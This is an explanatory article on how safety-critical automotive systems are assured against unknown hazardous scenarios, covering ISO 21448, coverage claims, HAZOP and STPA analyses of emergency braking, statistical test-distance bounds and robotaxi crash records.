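# Unknown unsafe scenarios and coverage claims in safety-critical assurance

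## Hazards, scenarios and what a coverage claim says

Safety assurance is the engineering discipline of showing, by argument and evidence, that a system that could injure or kill people is safe enough to use. Aircraft, railways, chemical plants and cars all go through some form of it. Engineers in these fields have to decide whether a system is safe enough, knowing that they have probably not thought of everything. The car industry uses the term "unknown unsafe scenario" for a course of events that leads to harm and that nobody has identified.

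A coverage claim is a statement that engineers have analysed or tested a given share of a system's hazards, of the scenarios it can meet, or of its expected use. Whether such a claim limits the unknown part, as it seems to, depends on which of these the share refers to, and much of the confusion about coverage claims comes from this difference.

### The basic terms, in one braking system

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system is small enough to illustrate all the terms. A radar or camera monitors the road ahead, and if the software detects an imminent collision, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) described SMIRK, an AEB system that brakes for pedestrians. They built it in a simulator and published its safety documentation in full.

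Harm is injury or damage to health, such as a pedestrian's broken leg. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the SMIRK team found two kinds. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for one who is not there, which they call ghost braking. They rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe of the two but also as easy to control, since the driver can still brake. Against ghost braking the driver can do almost nothing, so the more obvious hazard is not clearly the worse one. (In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, a search for hazards in a system's control loops, the word has a slightly different meaning: a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.)

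A scenario is a sequence of situations in which the system acts, including its surroundings and the other actors. For example, a car approaches a parked van at 60 km/h at dusk, and a child steps out from behind the van. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers take safety measures. If they add a second sensor that filters out most ghost detections, the risk of rear-end collisions caused by the remaining ones is residual. The acceptance criterion is the level of residual risk that the engineers judge reasonable.

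Engineers also distinguish between random and systematic failures. A random failure comes from wear or chance in hardware. For example, a solder joint in a radar can crack after years of vibration, and a manufacturer with enough radars on the road can measure how often that happens. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the specification or design and happens whenever the same conditions occur. In an example from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019), the software detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. Every car with that software will make the same error with every fast skateboarder, even when all its hardware is working.

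The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which designers intend a system to operate. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow and covers only country roads. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations that the system meets in use within the ODD. It includes, for example, how much of the driving happens at night and how often an object in the road is a person or a deer. A team can define its ODD precisely without having measured the operational profile.

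A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's safety case rests on 34 documents and data sets, from the requirements to a log of erroneous behaviour. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) describe the aim for automated vehicles as a defensible case that the residual risk is low enough for society to accept. They want engineers to develop this case alongside the system from the earliest stages.

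### What ISO 21448 adds to ISO 26262

The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It covers both the cracked solder joint and programming errors. ISO wrote it on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it works as specified, which is poorly suited to a system that interprets camera images of a street.

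ISO 21448 fills the gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from dangerous behaviour in a system that has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. ISO (2022) traces such behaviour to functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance. An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an AEB system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The limited accuracy of its perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that make the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition. Harm follows only if the scenario includes further conditions, such as a lorry close behind whose driver cannot stop in time.

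ISO concedes that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, but argues that they need their own measures. It excludes cyberattacks, which another standard covers, and deliberate abuse by the driver. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives an example of such abuse, a substitute hand that fools the sensor checking for hands on the wheel. The scenarios in question therefore come from traffic, weather and honest mistakes, and nobody chooses them to defeat the system.

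### The four categories

ISO sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether the system behaves safely in them. The 2019 specification numbers the resulting categories as areas.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the AEB stops for an adult crossing a dry road by day, and tests confirm it | Area 2: the AEB brakes for a certain road sign, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered the situation, and the AEB would cope | Area 3: nobody has considered the situation, and the AEB would not cope |

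The table gives no specific example for Area 3 because writing one down would make it a known unsafe scenario, which belongs in Area 2. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that SOTIF's explicit treatment of this category was new.

During development, tests, analysis or experience on the road should reveal dangerous scenarios, which moves them from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers should then improve the function, or restrict its use so that the scenarios no longer arise, which moves them to Area 1. In 2019, ISO asked for technical measures to reduce Area 2 to an acceptably small level. For Area 3, it asked only for as much reduction as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". Area 4 is included only for completeness.

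A scenario's category also depends on the system, so a software update can make a safe scenario unsafe without anyone noticing. Changes in the world matter too. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point to a provision of the 2022 standard under which new traffic rules or environmental conditions can reopen the risk evaluation after release. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase for this sort of reason. Even so, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) finds that the standard optimistically assumes developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment.

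The 2019 specification referred to "known unsafe" and "unknown unsafe" scenarios. The full standard of 2022 replaced "unsafe" with "hazardous", and a hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that readers can still interpret "hazardous event" in two ways, and that the ambiguity spreads to related terms. Here, "unknown hazardous scenario" and "unknown unsafe scenario" mean the same thing.

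A second change, to what the size of an area represents, matters more for coverage. In 2019 ISO described the size of each area as a proportion of scenarios and inferred acceptable risk from small areas. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, size in the 2022 text represents the number of scenarios in an area, not their risk, which also depends on their probability and the severity of the harm. A thousand dangerous scenarios that almost never occur may matter less than one that occurs every rainy evening. A second edition is now in preparation, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, gives 3 July 2026 as the start date of the working-draft study.

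### Three different percentages

Engineers use "coverage" for at least three claims. Hazard coverage is the share of a system's hazards that the analysis has identified. Scenario coverage is the share of a defined space of scenarios that the team has tested. Use coverage is the share of expected use that the tested situations represent, weighted by how often each occurs.

An invented test campaign for an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system shows how widely hazards, scenarios and coverage claims can diverge. The team's hazard analysis identifies four hazards: the car fails to brake, brakes too weakly, stops braking too early, or brakes hard for no reason. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) derives a similar list using HAZOP, a technique that applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intended behaviour. Nobody on the team has thought of a fifth hazard, in which the system keeps the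 brakes on after an emergency stop and leaves the car stranded in a live lane.

The team then divides its scenario space by light (day or night), weather (dry, rain or snow) and the obstacle ahead (car, pedestrian, cyclist or animal). That makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 cells. The track is only available in dry weather, so the team tests only the eight dry cells. According to traffic data, 90% of the encounters that matter happen in dry weather, 9% in rain and 1% in snow.

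| Claim | What the team divides by what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard coverage | 4 identified hazards out of 5 | 80% |
| Scenario coverage | 8 tested cells out of 24 | 33% |
| Use coverage | encounters in the tested cells out of all encounters | 90% |

All three figures are correct for the same campaign. If the team had tested the sixteen rain and snow cells instead, scenario coverage would have doubled to 67%, use coverage would have fallen to 10%, and hazard coverage would have stayed the same.

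The figures also overstate how thoroughly the team has tested. A cell counts as covered once the team has run a test in it, whatever the result, and a single run at 30 km/h covers a cell that also contains every encounter at 80 km/h. If the engineers stop recording when the car comes to a halt, as they naturally might, the team could report 90% coverage without ever observing the fifth of the five hazards.

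Published methods keep some of these claims separate. For evasive manoeuvres, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) first builds a test set that satisfies coverage constraints, such as testing both ends of each factor's range, and then adds tests to refine a risk-weighted estimate of performance. The standard separates the claims less clearly. In the passages that Reichenbächer and colleagues cite, the test strategy has to consider "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", which sounds like scenario coverage, while the evaluation of unknown scenarios has to cover the possible space representatively, which is closer to use coverage.

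### The missing denominator

The 80% in the table depends on knowing that there are five hazards, which only the inventor of the example knows. The team has a list of four, so by its own count it has identified all of them. It can't calculate the real percentage because the total includes hazards it hasn't identified.

Scenario coverage has a denominator, the number of cells in the grid, but the team chose the grid. If the team merges rain and snow into "wet", the grid shrinks from 24 cells to 16, and the same eight tests cover 50% instead of 33%. The grid also omits low sun, which can blind a camera, and no amount of testing within the 24 cells will add it.

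The probabilities in use coverage add up to one even if the profile that supplies them omits some kinds of event. A profile built from past records gives no weight to kinds of event missing from those records, unless someone adds an estimate for them. *CUBICS* (2026), a recent proposal for estimating the performance of machine-learned components, still lists uncertain or changing operational profiles and unknown scenarios among the unsolved problems of scenario-based assurance. The untested 10% may also carry more or less than 10% of the risk. Snow, for example, makes up 1% of encounters but could easily account for far more than 1% of injuries.

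Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found 16 methods for evaluating residual risk in ISO 21448, but no metric for the size of the hazardous set or the completeness of scenario coverage. They hold that calculating residual risk requires completeness with respect to the real world, which they consider infeasible. For their own review of 159 articles on generating test scenarios, they had to use an existing five-level description of road scenes, ranging from the course of the road to the weather, as their measure. Testers can use this description to identify which kinds of element a test suite lacks, but not what the five levels themselves omit.

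Capture-recapture, a statistical technique first used to count animals, can help estimate how many hazards a search has missed. Suppose two analysts search independently and each finds four hazards, two of which are the same. Together they have found six different hazards. The usual estimate of the total is 4 × 4 / 2, or eight, so about two are still missing. Borg and colleagues applied the technique to the findings of separate reviewers to estimate how much work remained in their requirements documents. The estimate assumes that the analysts' findings are independent, but analysts with the same training tend to overlook the same hazards, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. If both find the same four hazards, the formula gives a total of four, and none appear to be missing.

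Engineers have responded to the problem in three main ways. Some rely on systematic hazard analysis, arguing that a disciplined search of the design will find the hazards that matter, even if nobody can say what fraction of the total they are. Others rely on statistical bounds, arguing that enough representative testing can put an upper bound on the combined probability of harm from known and unknown scenarios, whether or not anyone has listed them. A third group would drop the coverage claim, confine the system to conditions in which its mistakes do limited damage, and monitor it in use for whatever the analysis missed.

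## The case for systematic hazard analysis: how HAZOP and STPA search for hazards

The first argument for systematic hazard analysis is that a team that has to ask the same questions about every part of a design will find hazards that the same people would miss in a brainstorming session. Tests would miss many of these hazards too, because people don't write tests for situations they haven't imagined. In *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace brainstorming altogether with a procedure concrete enough to automate.

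The other argument is that analysis can start before there is anything to test, because it needs only a drawing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) cites a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage, and that changing them later may be enormously expensive or infeasible. The figure is old and probably less precise than it looks, but moving a valve on paper is clearly cheaper than moving it in a finished plant.

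Leveson and Thomas write that STPA can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. In ISO 21448 terms, it would move scenarios from the unknown unsafe area to the known unsafe area before anyone has built the car. They also want the analysis to include software and human operators, and to yield requirements that a designer can trace back to a hazard. By their account, in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, and cost much less. These claims come from the method's own developers, who refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on STPA for some of the evidence. The claims are best checked against trials of the methods.

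### Following failures forward and accidents backward

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists every component and every way it can fail, then follows each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. For an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, one row of the team's table might begin with a corroded radar connector. The radar sends nothing, the controller registers an empty road, and the car doesn't brake. The team rates each row by severity and likelihood and deals with the worst ones first. Because the parts list is finite, the team knows when it has finished. But FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, and it doesn't cover accidents in which every part works.

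Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works backward. The team writes "the car hits a pedestrian" at the top and asks what could cause it. Some causes are enough on their own, such as brakes that don't respond, and the team joins these with an OR gate. Others lead to the accident only in combination, such as a failed radar and a failed camera, and these go under an AND gate. If each sensor fails on one trip in 1,000, both fail on one trip in a million, but only if the failures are independent.

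Failures often aren't independent. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose ventilation system was supposed to clear smoke if a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation valves, so the same fault produced the smoke and disabled the protection against it.

Engineers still trace causes backward this way, including for machine-learned components. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard is that the feature switches on where the driver still needs to steer. The feature received the lowest rating under ISO 26262, with no special safety requirement, because the driver remains responsible for the car. A cause tree showed how a hidden flaw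 in what the perception software had learned could produce the hazard anyway.

### HAZOP on one pipe

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP for chemical plants in the 1960s. A HAZOP team starts from what the designers intend each part of the plant to do, then imagines departures from that intention.

The team first divides the plant's piping diagram into nodes, which are sections small enough to have a single purpose. For each node, it writes down the design intent and the relevant parameters, such as flow, temperature, pressure and composition. It combines a parameter with a guide word to get a deviation, so "no" and "flow" become "no flow". The standard guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", with a few extra ones about timing for sequential processes. For each deviation that makes sense, the team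 looks for causes, then consequences, and then checks whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

A hypothetical reactor gives off heat while operators feed a chemical into it. The node is the pipe that supplies cooling water to the jacket around the reactor. Its design intent is to deliver 20 cubic metres of water per hour at 15 °C while the feed is running.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | What the team might ask for |
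|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump stops, or a fitter leaves a valve shut after maintenance | The reactor overheats and may burst | An interlock that stops the feed when the water stops |
| Less flow | Scale narrows the pipe over several months | The temperature creeps up, perhaps without setting off an alarm | A low-flow alarm |
| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The reaction stalls, the chemical builds up unreacted, and it all reacts at once when the temperature recovers | A limit on the feed while the reactor is cold |
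| Reverse flow | The pump stops while the jacket wall is leaking | Chemicals from the reactor enter the site's water system | A non-return valve |
| Something other than water | A contractor connects the wrong hose | The liquid cools poorly or reacts with a leak | Couplings that fit only one supply |

"More flow" of coolant shows why people like the method. A group brainstorming about an overheating reactor might never bring up too much cooling, because it sounds harmless. HAZOP requires the team to consider it, but somebody in the room still has to know that unreacted chemical can accumulate in a cold reactor.

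### Accidents in which nothing has failed

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, objects that the older methods look for the wrong kind of cause. They divide a system into parts or chains of events, analyse these separately and combine the results. That works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and feedback loops and other indirect effects don't matter. Leveson and Thomas argue that these assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems of the past, but not for systems with a lot of software, where parts that all meet their requirements can still combine to cause an accident.

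One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground, and very sensitive sensors on the legs were there to report the contact. Unfolding the legs also made these sensors give false signals. The engineers expected this behaviour, but it wasn't in the software requirements, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that point. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. (No telemetry came back from the descent, so this is the likeliest explanation and not a proven one.)

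A less serious case occurred on car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. A car parked on a moving ferry meets that condition, so the devices disabled all the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

The objection applies almost completely to FMEA, since neither case had a failed part to start from. It applies less well to HAZOP. Leveson and Thomas group HAZOP with the failure-based methods, but they also note that it starts from a deviation rather than a failure, which matters quite a lot in practice.

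Suppose a computer controls the reactor's feed and water valves. It is specified to hold every valve in position when any alarm sounds, so that an operator can investigate. A gearbox's low-oil alarm sounds just after the computer opens the feed valve and just before it opens the water valve. The computer therefore holds the feed valve open and the water valve closed, and the reactor overheats. A HAZOP team would consider this accident under "no flow", and a good team might work out the cause. But the gearbox is in a different node, so nothing in the node under review would prompt the team to consider it. The alarm rule is also part of the intended design, which the team assumes is safe.

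### STPA on an emergency brake

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens because software, a person or an organisation that should have kept the system within safe limits gave the wrong command, or gave a command that was not carried out properly. Sharma and colleagues applied the method to the AEB of a self-driving car with no human driver to take over, and their analysis can illustrate all four steps.

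**Losses and hazards.** The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent. Sharma and colleagues chose three accidents: the car hits a mobile object, it hits an immobile object, or its passengers are injured without a collision. They had started with finer categories, including one for stationary objects, but dropped them after realising that wind could set a dustbin rolling. They then listed hazards, such as the car failing to keep a minimum safe distance from an object ahead, entering a prohibited area, or braking too hard for its occupants' safety. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, so "brake failure" counts as a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components this early makes it easy to overlook other causes.

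**Control structure.** Next, the team draws a diagram of who or what controls what. It shows information and authority but not wiring. The AEB controller commands the brakes to apply between 0% and 100% force, and the brakes act on the vehicle. Sensors measure the vehicle and its surroundings, and their data goes back to the controller through software that estimates the current situation. The controller keeps a process model, its internal picture of the world, which includes where objects are and how fast the car is closing on them.

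**Unsafe control actions.** For each command in the diagram, the team considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The controller might not give it, might give it when it shouldn't, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might hold it for the wrong duration. The first two rows below are the two results that Sharma and colleagues print, and the other rows are illustrations in the same form.

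| How the braking command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller sends no command when an object is so close that a collision is imminent | Too close to an object ahead |
| Given, but too weak | The controller commands less force than it needs to at that distance | Too close to an object ahead |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The controller commands full force on a clear road | Excessive braking forces |
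| Given too late | The controller starts to brake when even full force can no longer stop the car in time | Too close to an object ahead |
| Stopped too soon | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still closing on the object | Too close to an object ahead |
| Applied too long | The controller keeps the brakes on after the danger has passed, with the car in a live lane | None of those listed so far |

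The last row contains the hazard that the invented test team overlooked, a car that stays stranded after an emergency stop. Leveson and Thomas say that if an unsafe control action matches no hazard on the list, the list may be incomplete, and the team should go back and add the missing hazard. This is probably the best argument for the approach, because the team would have had to consider the duration question even if no one had thought of a stranded car.

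Still, a team can answer the question and miss the danger. Sharma and colleagues considered the case where delayed sensor data keeps the brake on after the hazard has gone. They mention that the unnecessary halt could let somebody infer personal information about the occupants, but not that another vehicle could run into the car.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team asks why each unsafe control action would occur. The controller might send no command with a child in front of the car because its process model shows a clear road. In one scenario from Sharma and colleagues, the software miscalculates a moving object's path and places it farther from the car than it really is. ISO's skateboarder, whom the software detects but then rejects for moving too fast, would also fit here. The team also considers correct commands that don't work, as when the brakes grip but the wheels slide on a wet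 surface. Engineers then turn the scenarios into requirements, for example that the software must keep tracking a person who moves faster than a walker.

In his introduction to STPA, Thomas (2024) fits the lander crash into this form. The unsafe control action is a command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air. The process model wrongly places the spacecraft on the ground, and the feedback behind that error is a touchdown signal caused by the legs vibrating as they unfold. The account is clear, but Thomas wrote it knowing what had caused the crash. An analyst working before the launch would have had to think of the leg vibration without that knowledge.

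### What each method can finish

A HAZOP team can consider every combination of guide word, parameter and node. A plant with 40 nodes, four parameters per node and seven guide words has 40 × 4 × 7 = 1,120 combinations. The team can cross out the meaningless ones, such as "reverse temperature", and truthfully report that it has considered all the rest.

An STPA analysis can cover every combination of a control action and the four ways it can be unsafe. A control structure with 25 control actions gives 25 × 4 = 100 questions, or slightly fewer, since duration doesn't apply to a command that is a single click. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is logically convincing, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in content, timing or duration. The list is complete partly because "given when it shouldn't be" is so broad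 that it also has to cover commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction.

A finite list of questions can have an unlimited number of answers, because each unsafe control action must include the context that makes it unsafe. If ten yes-or-no conditions matter to a brake (wet road, trailer attached and so on), there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts for each of the 100 questions, or 102,400 in all, and those cover only the conditions the team thought of. A team can also fill a slot without finding anything. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reused an expert analysis of an AEB as a baseline, and that analysis has this entry for duration: "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard." The entry doesn't specify when this happens or how long is too long.

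The larger limit is that both methods depend on a model that may be incomplete. If the HAZOP team leaves a drain pipe off the diagram, it won't ask any of the questions about that pipe, and if the STPA team leaves out a control action, it won't ask the four questions about that action. In the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, the car has an ordinary braking system as well as the AEB, which takes over in an emergency. Their control diagram includes the AEB controller but not the ordinary braking controller, so it doesn't lead the analyst to ask what happens if one controller releases the brakes while the other applies them. A careful analyst could still find this case in the last step, because the Handbook includes conflicting commands from other controllers among the causes to consider, but the procedure was meant to depend less on the analyst.

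A team using STPA can recover from some mistakes in the diagram. If it mislabels a command as feedback, it won't consider that command when it looks for unsafe control actions, but it will find the same scenarios later when it looks at missing or delayed feedback. Hazards that depend on physical layout are harder to catch. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure doesn't typically capture how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread, so it wouldn't show that the cables of the main and backup sensors run through the same duct. This is one reason to use several methods. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, recommends STPA as a supplement to HAZOP and other established analyses.

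The search for loss scenarios has no natural end. Berger finds the Handbook's account of this step rather vague. Seven years after co-writing the Handbook, Thomas (2025) set out a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4*, partly to provide a way to review whether the scenarios are complete and find gaps.

Sharma and colleagues built their own grid of causes. It combines four parts of the control loop, four ways the information can be wrong (missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed) and four reasons for the problem, giving 64 combinations. The reasons are spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure. They don't include a flawed specification, although the researchers' diagram of the control loop includes flaws in the creation of the control algorithm. A team could therefore work through all 64 combinations without being prompted to look for the kind of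 error that probably destroyed the Mars lander.

They also state that their analysis assumes every component works correctly and has been properly maintained, and that it excludes the effect of worn tyres on braking. They count such assumptions as part of the residual risk. That seems right, but it leaves some of the analysis's unknowns to whoever has to estimate that risk.

### Letting a language model fill in the table

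Answering a hundred similar questions is tedious, and several groups have given the task to language models. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency braking system and a system that manages electricity demand, then compared the results with published expert analyses. They concentrated on unsafe control actions and left out loss scenarios and requirements. ChatGPT wasn't reliable enough to work alone, but experts who interacted with it frequently could do better than experts working without it. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more pertinent but less comprehensive, which is a drawback because STPA is valued mainly for its breadth.

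Models have improved a great deal since then, so the reliability finding may not carry over, but the paper's account of what a model could contribute still makes sense. A language model is trained on much of the published literature, so it may remind a team of a well-known hazard that the team has overlooked in its own system. It is less useful for hazards too new or too specific for anyone to have written about, and the analysis will still miss hazards that neither the experts nor the model can identify.

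*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and unsafe type, so the model can't choose which ones to consider. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why it doesn't apply. According to the paper, such tools without guardrails cite safety standards that don't exist and produce requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The tool automatically checks for errors of this sort before it will export a finished report.

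The slots guarantee that the form is full, but not how much a model finds while filling it. In one test, the tool analysed its own design, and the results were checked for 29 safety principles written for it. Using the same form, a strong pair of models recovered 26 of the principles and a weaker pair recovered 15. This was much easier than a search for unknown hazards, because the prompt already encoded the principles. The scoring was also crude, since a program looked for matching words and its verdicts agreed only modestly with those of a second language model acting as judge.

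The model also writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure freely, before the tool creates any slots. If it leaves out the ordinary braking controller, the tool will still generate every question about the remaining controllers, and the form will look complete. The tool can compare the controllers that different models list, which might expose the gap, but models trained on much the same text may well leave out the same controller.

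## The case for statistical bounds: how ISO 21448 treats unknown unsafe scenarios

A hazard that no analyst has thought of still causes accidents at some rate, and engineers can put an upper bound on that rate without knowing the cause. Similarly, a life insurer can estimate a forty-year-old's risk of dying without listing every possible cause, because it knows how many forty-year-olds die each year, and that count includes deaths from causes nobody would have listed.

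For cars, the argument is that every mile of ordinary driving is a sample of whatever can happen on the road, so a rare hazard is as rare in testing as it is afterwards. If a car covers enough representative miles and does almost no harm, then harm from all causes together must be rare. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, call this average rate of harm the macroscopic risk, as opposed to the microscopic risk in a single scenario.

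ISO 21448 relies on this argument more than it used to. The 2019 specification called for only reasonable effort against unknown unsafe scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues summarise the 2022 standard as requiring test results to show that the residual risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The recommended methods include exploring real traffic and running test fleets for long periods.

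### From unintended braking to a test distance

The standard illustrates the calculation with an AEB system that brakes for no reason, and Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation step by step. The first step is to decide whether this hazardous behaviour matters. It does, because drivers behind can't always avoid a collision, and the collision can injure people.

Next, the team chooses a benchmark, which is something to compare the risk with. ISO's example uses rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. An AEB system exists to prevent these collisions, so it shouldn't brake for no reason more often than people run into the car in front. The benchmark B is the average distance between such collisions:

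B = M / A

M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. If vehicles in a hypothetical country drive 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, B is 3 million km. The acceptance criterion is at most one unintended braking per 3 million km. ISO suggests using the high end of the estimate for M and the low end for A, which makes B longer and the criterion stricter. A team can also add a safety factor.

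This benchmark is strict in one respect, since most unintended braking hurts nobody. It is also lenient, because it credits an AEB system with preventing every rear-end collision, which no such system can do.

The team needs a validation target because the acceptance criterion doesn't specify what to test. ISO defines this target as a value used to argue that the criterion is met. One of its examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. For the AEB system, the target is a distance that the test cars must drive without braking unnecessarily. If they brake unnecessarily even once, the system fails, and the engineers may have to change it and start a new test, depending on how serious the event was.

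The team can count unintended braking events without knowing what caused them, so the count includes braking triggered by a road sign, a steel plate or a reflection that nobody has imagined. But someone has to identify unintended braking as a hazardous behaviour first, and the team has to repeat the whole calculation for each hazardous behaviour on its list. A car that stays stranded in a live lane after a justified emergency stop would pass a test that counts only unintended braking.

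A team can avoid that problem by counting injuries or deaths, whatever the car did to cause them. The team then does not need to name the behaviour in advance, but deaths are far rarer than braking errors, so the test takes far longer.

### How far a car has to drive

Suppose dangerous events happen at an average rate of λ per mile, independently of one another. Divide a drive of d miles into n short stretches, each with a probability λd/n of an event. The probability of completing every stretch without one is (1 − λd/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λd) as the stretches get shorter.

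Now let λ be the highest acceptable rate. A car exactly that bad would complete the drive by luck with probability e^(−λd), and a worse car would do so less often. The team wants this probability to be no more than some small number α:

e^(−λd) ≤ α, and therefore d ≥ −ln(α) / λ

The confidence level is 1 − α. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the car has to drive without an event for three times the average distance between events at the limit rate.

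ISO's example uses 67% confidence, and the standard sets no minimum. In the imaginary country, the AEB system would need 3.3 million km at 67% and 13.8 million km at 99%, about 4.2 times as far. (Betschinske and colleagues give the factor as 4.6, which would be right for a starting point of 63%.)

At a 95% confidence level, a car that isn't good enough passes at most 5% of the time, but a car that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough. If nearly all the designs tested are bad, most of those that pass could be bad too. Calculating the chance that a car that passes is good enough requires an assumption about how likely each accident rate was before the test. Betschinske and colleagues trace ISO's formula to a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright, who treated all rates as equally likely beforehand and arrived at the same distance.

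The best-known use of the formula is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. The American death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so λ is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the distance required without a death is 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The table also gives the distance for a test that allows one death, using the same statistical model.

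| Confidence that the death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 102 million | 211 million |
| 90% | 211 million | 357 million |
| 95% | 275 million | 435 million |
| 99% | 422 million | 609 million |

These are minimum distances, and a car that meets the safety limit will often fail a test this short. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a car much safer than the limit or a longer test that allows some deaths.

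### The robotaxi record by late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has now driven almost that far. On 24 September 2026, it reported more than 270 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June, in five American metropolitan areas. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, it reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, regardless of fault.

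The figures for serious injuries are strong evidence. Waymo's safety data to March 2026, covering about 220 million miles, show 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. A fleet whose true average over this distance was 7.8 crashes would have three or fewer by luck only 5% of the time. If the benchmark is fair, the true rate is probably at least 84% below it.

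The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles would produce about three. A fleet with that same rate would have one death or none about a fifth of the time. The record contains at least one death, described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, which left the scene. The Waymo car doesn't seem to be at fault on those facts, but a count that ignores fault has to include the death. The comparison is rough in any case, because the national rate includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive.

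The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers first had to exclude minor bumps that a human driver would never have reported. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

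Other operators don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for their cars. The public record supports a claim only about Waymo, in the places where it drives.

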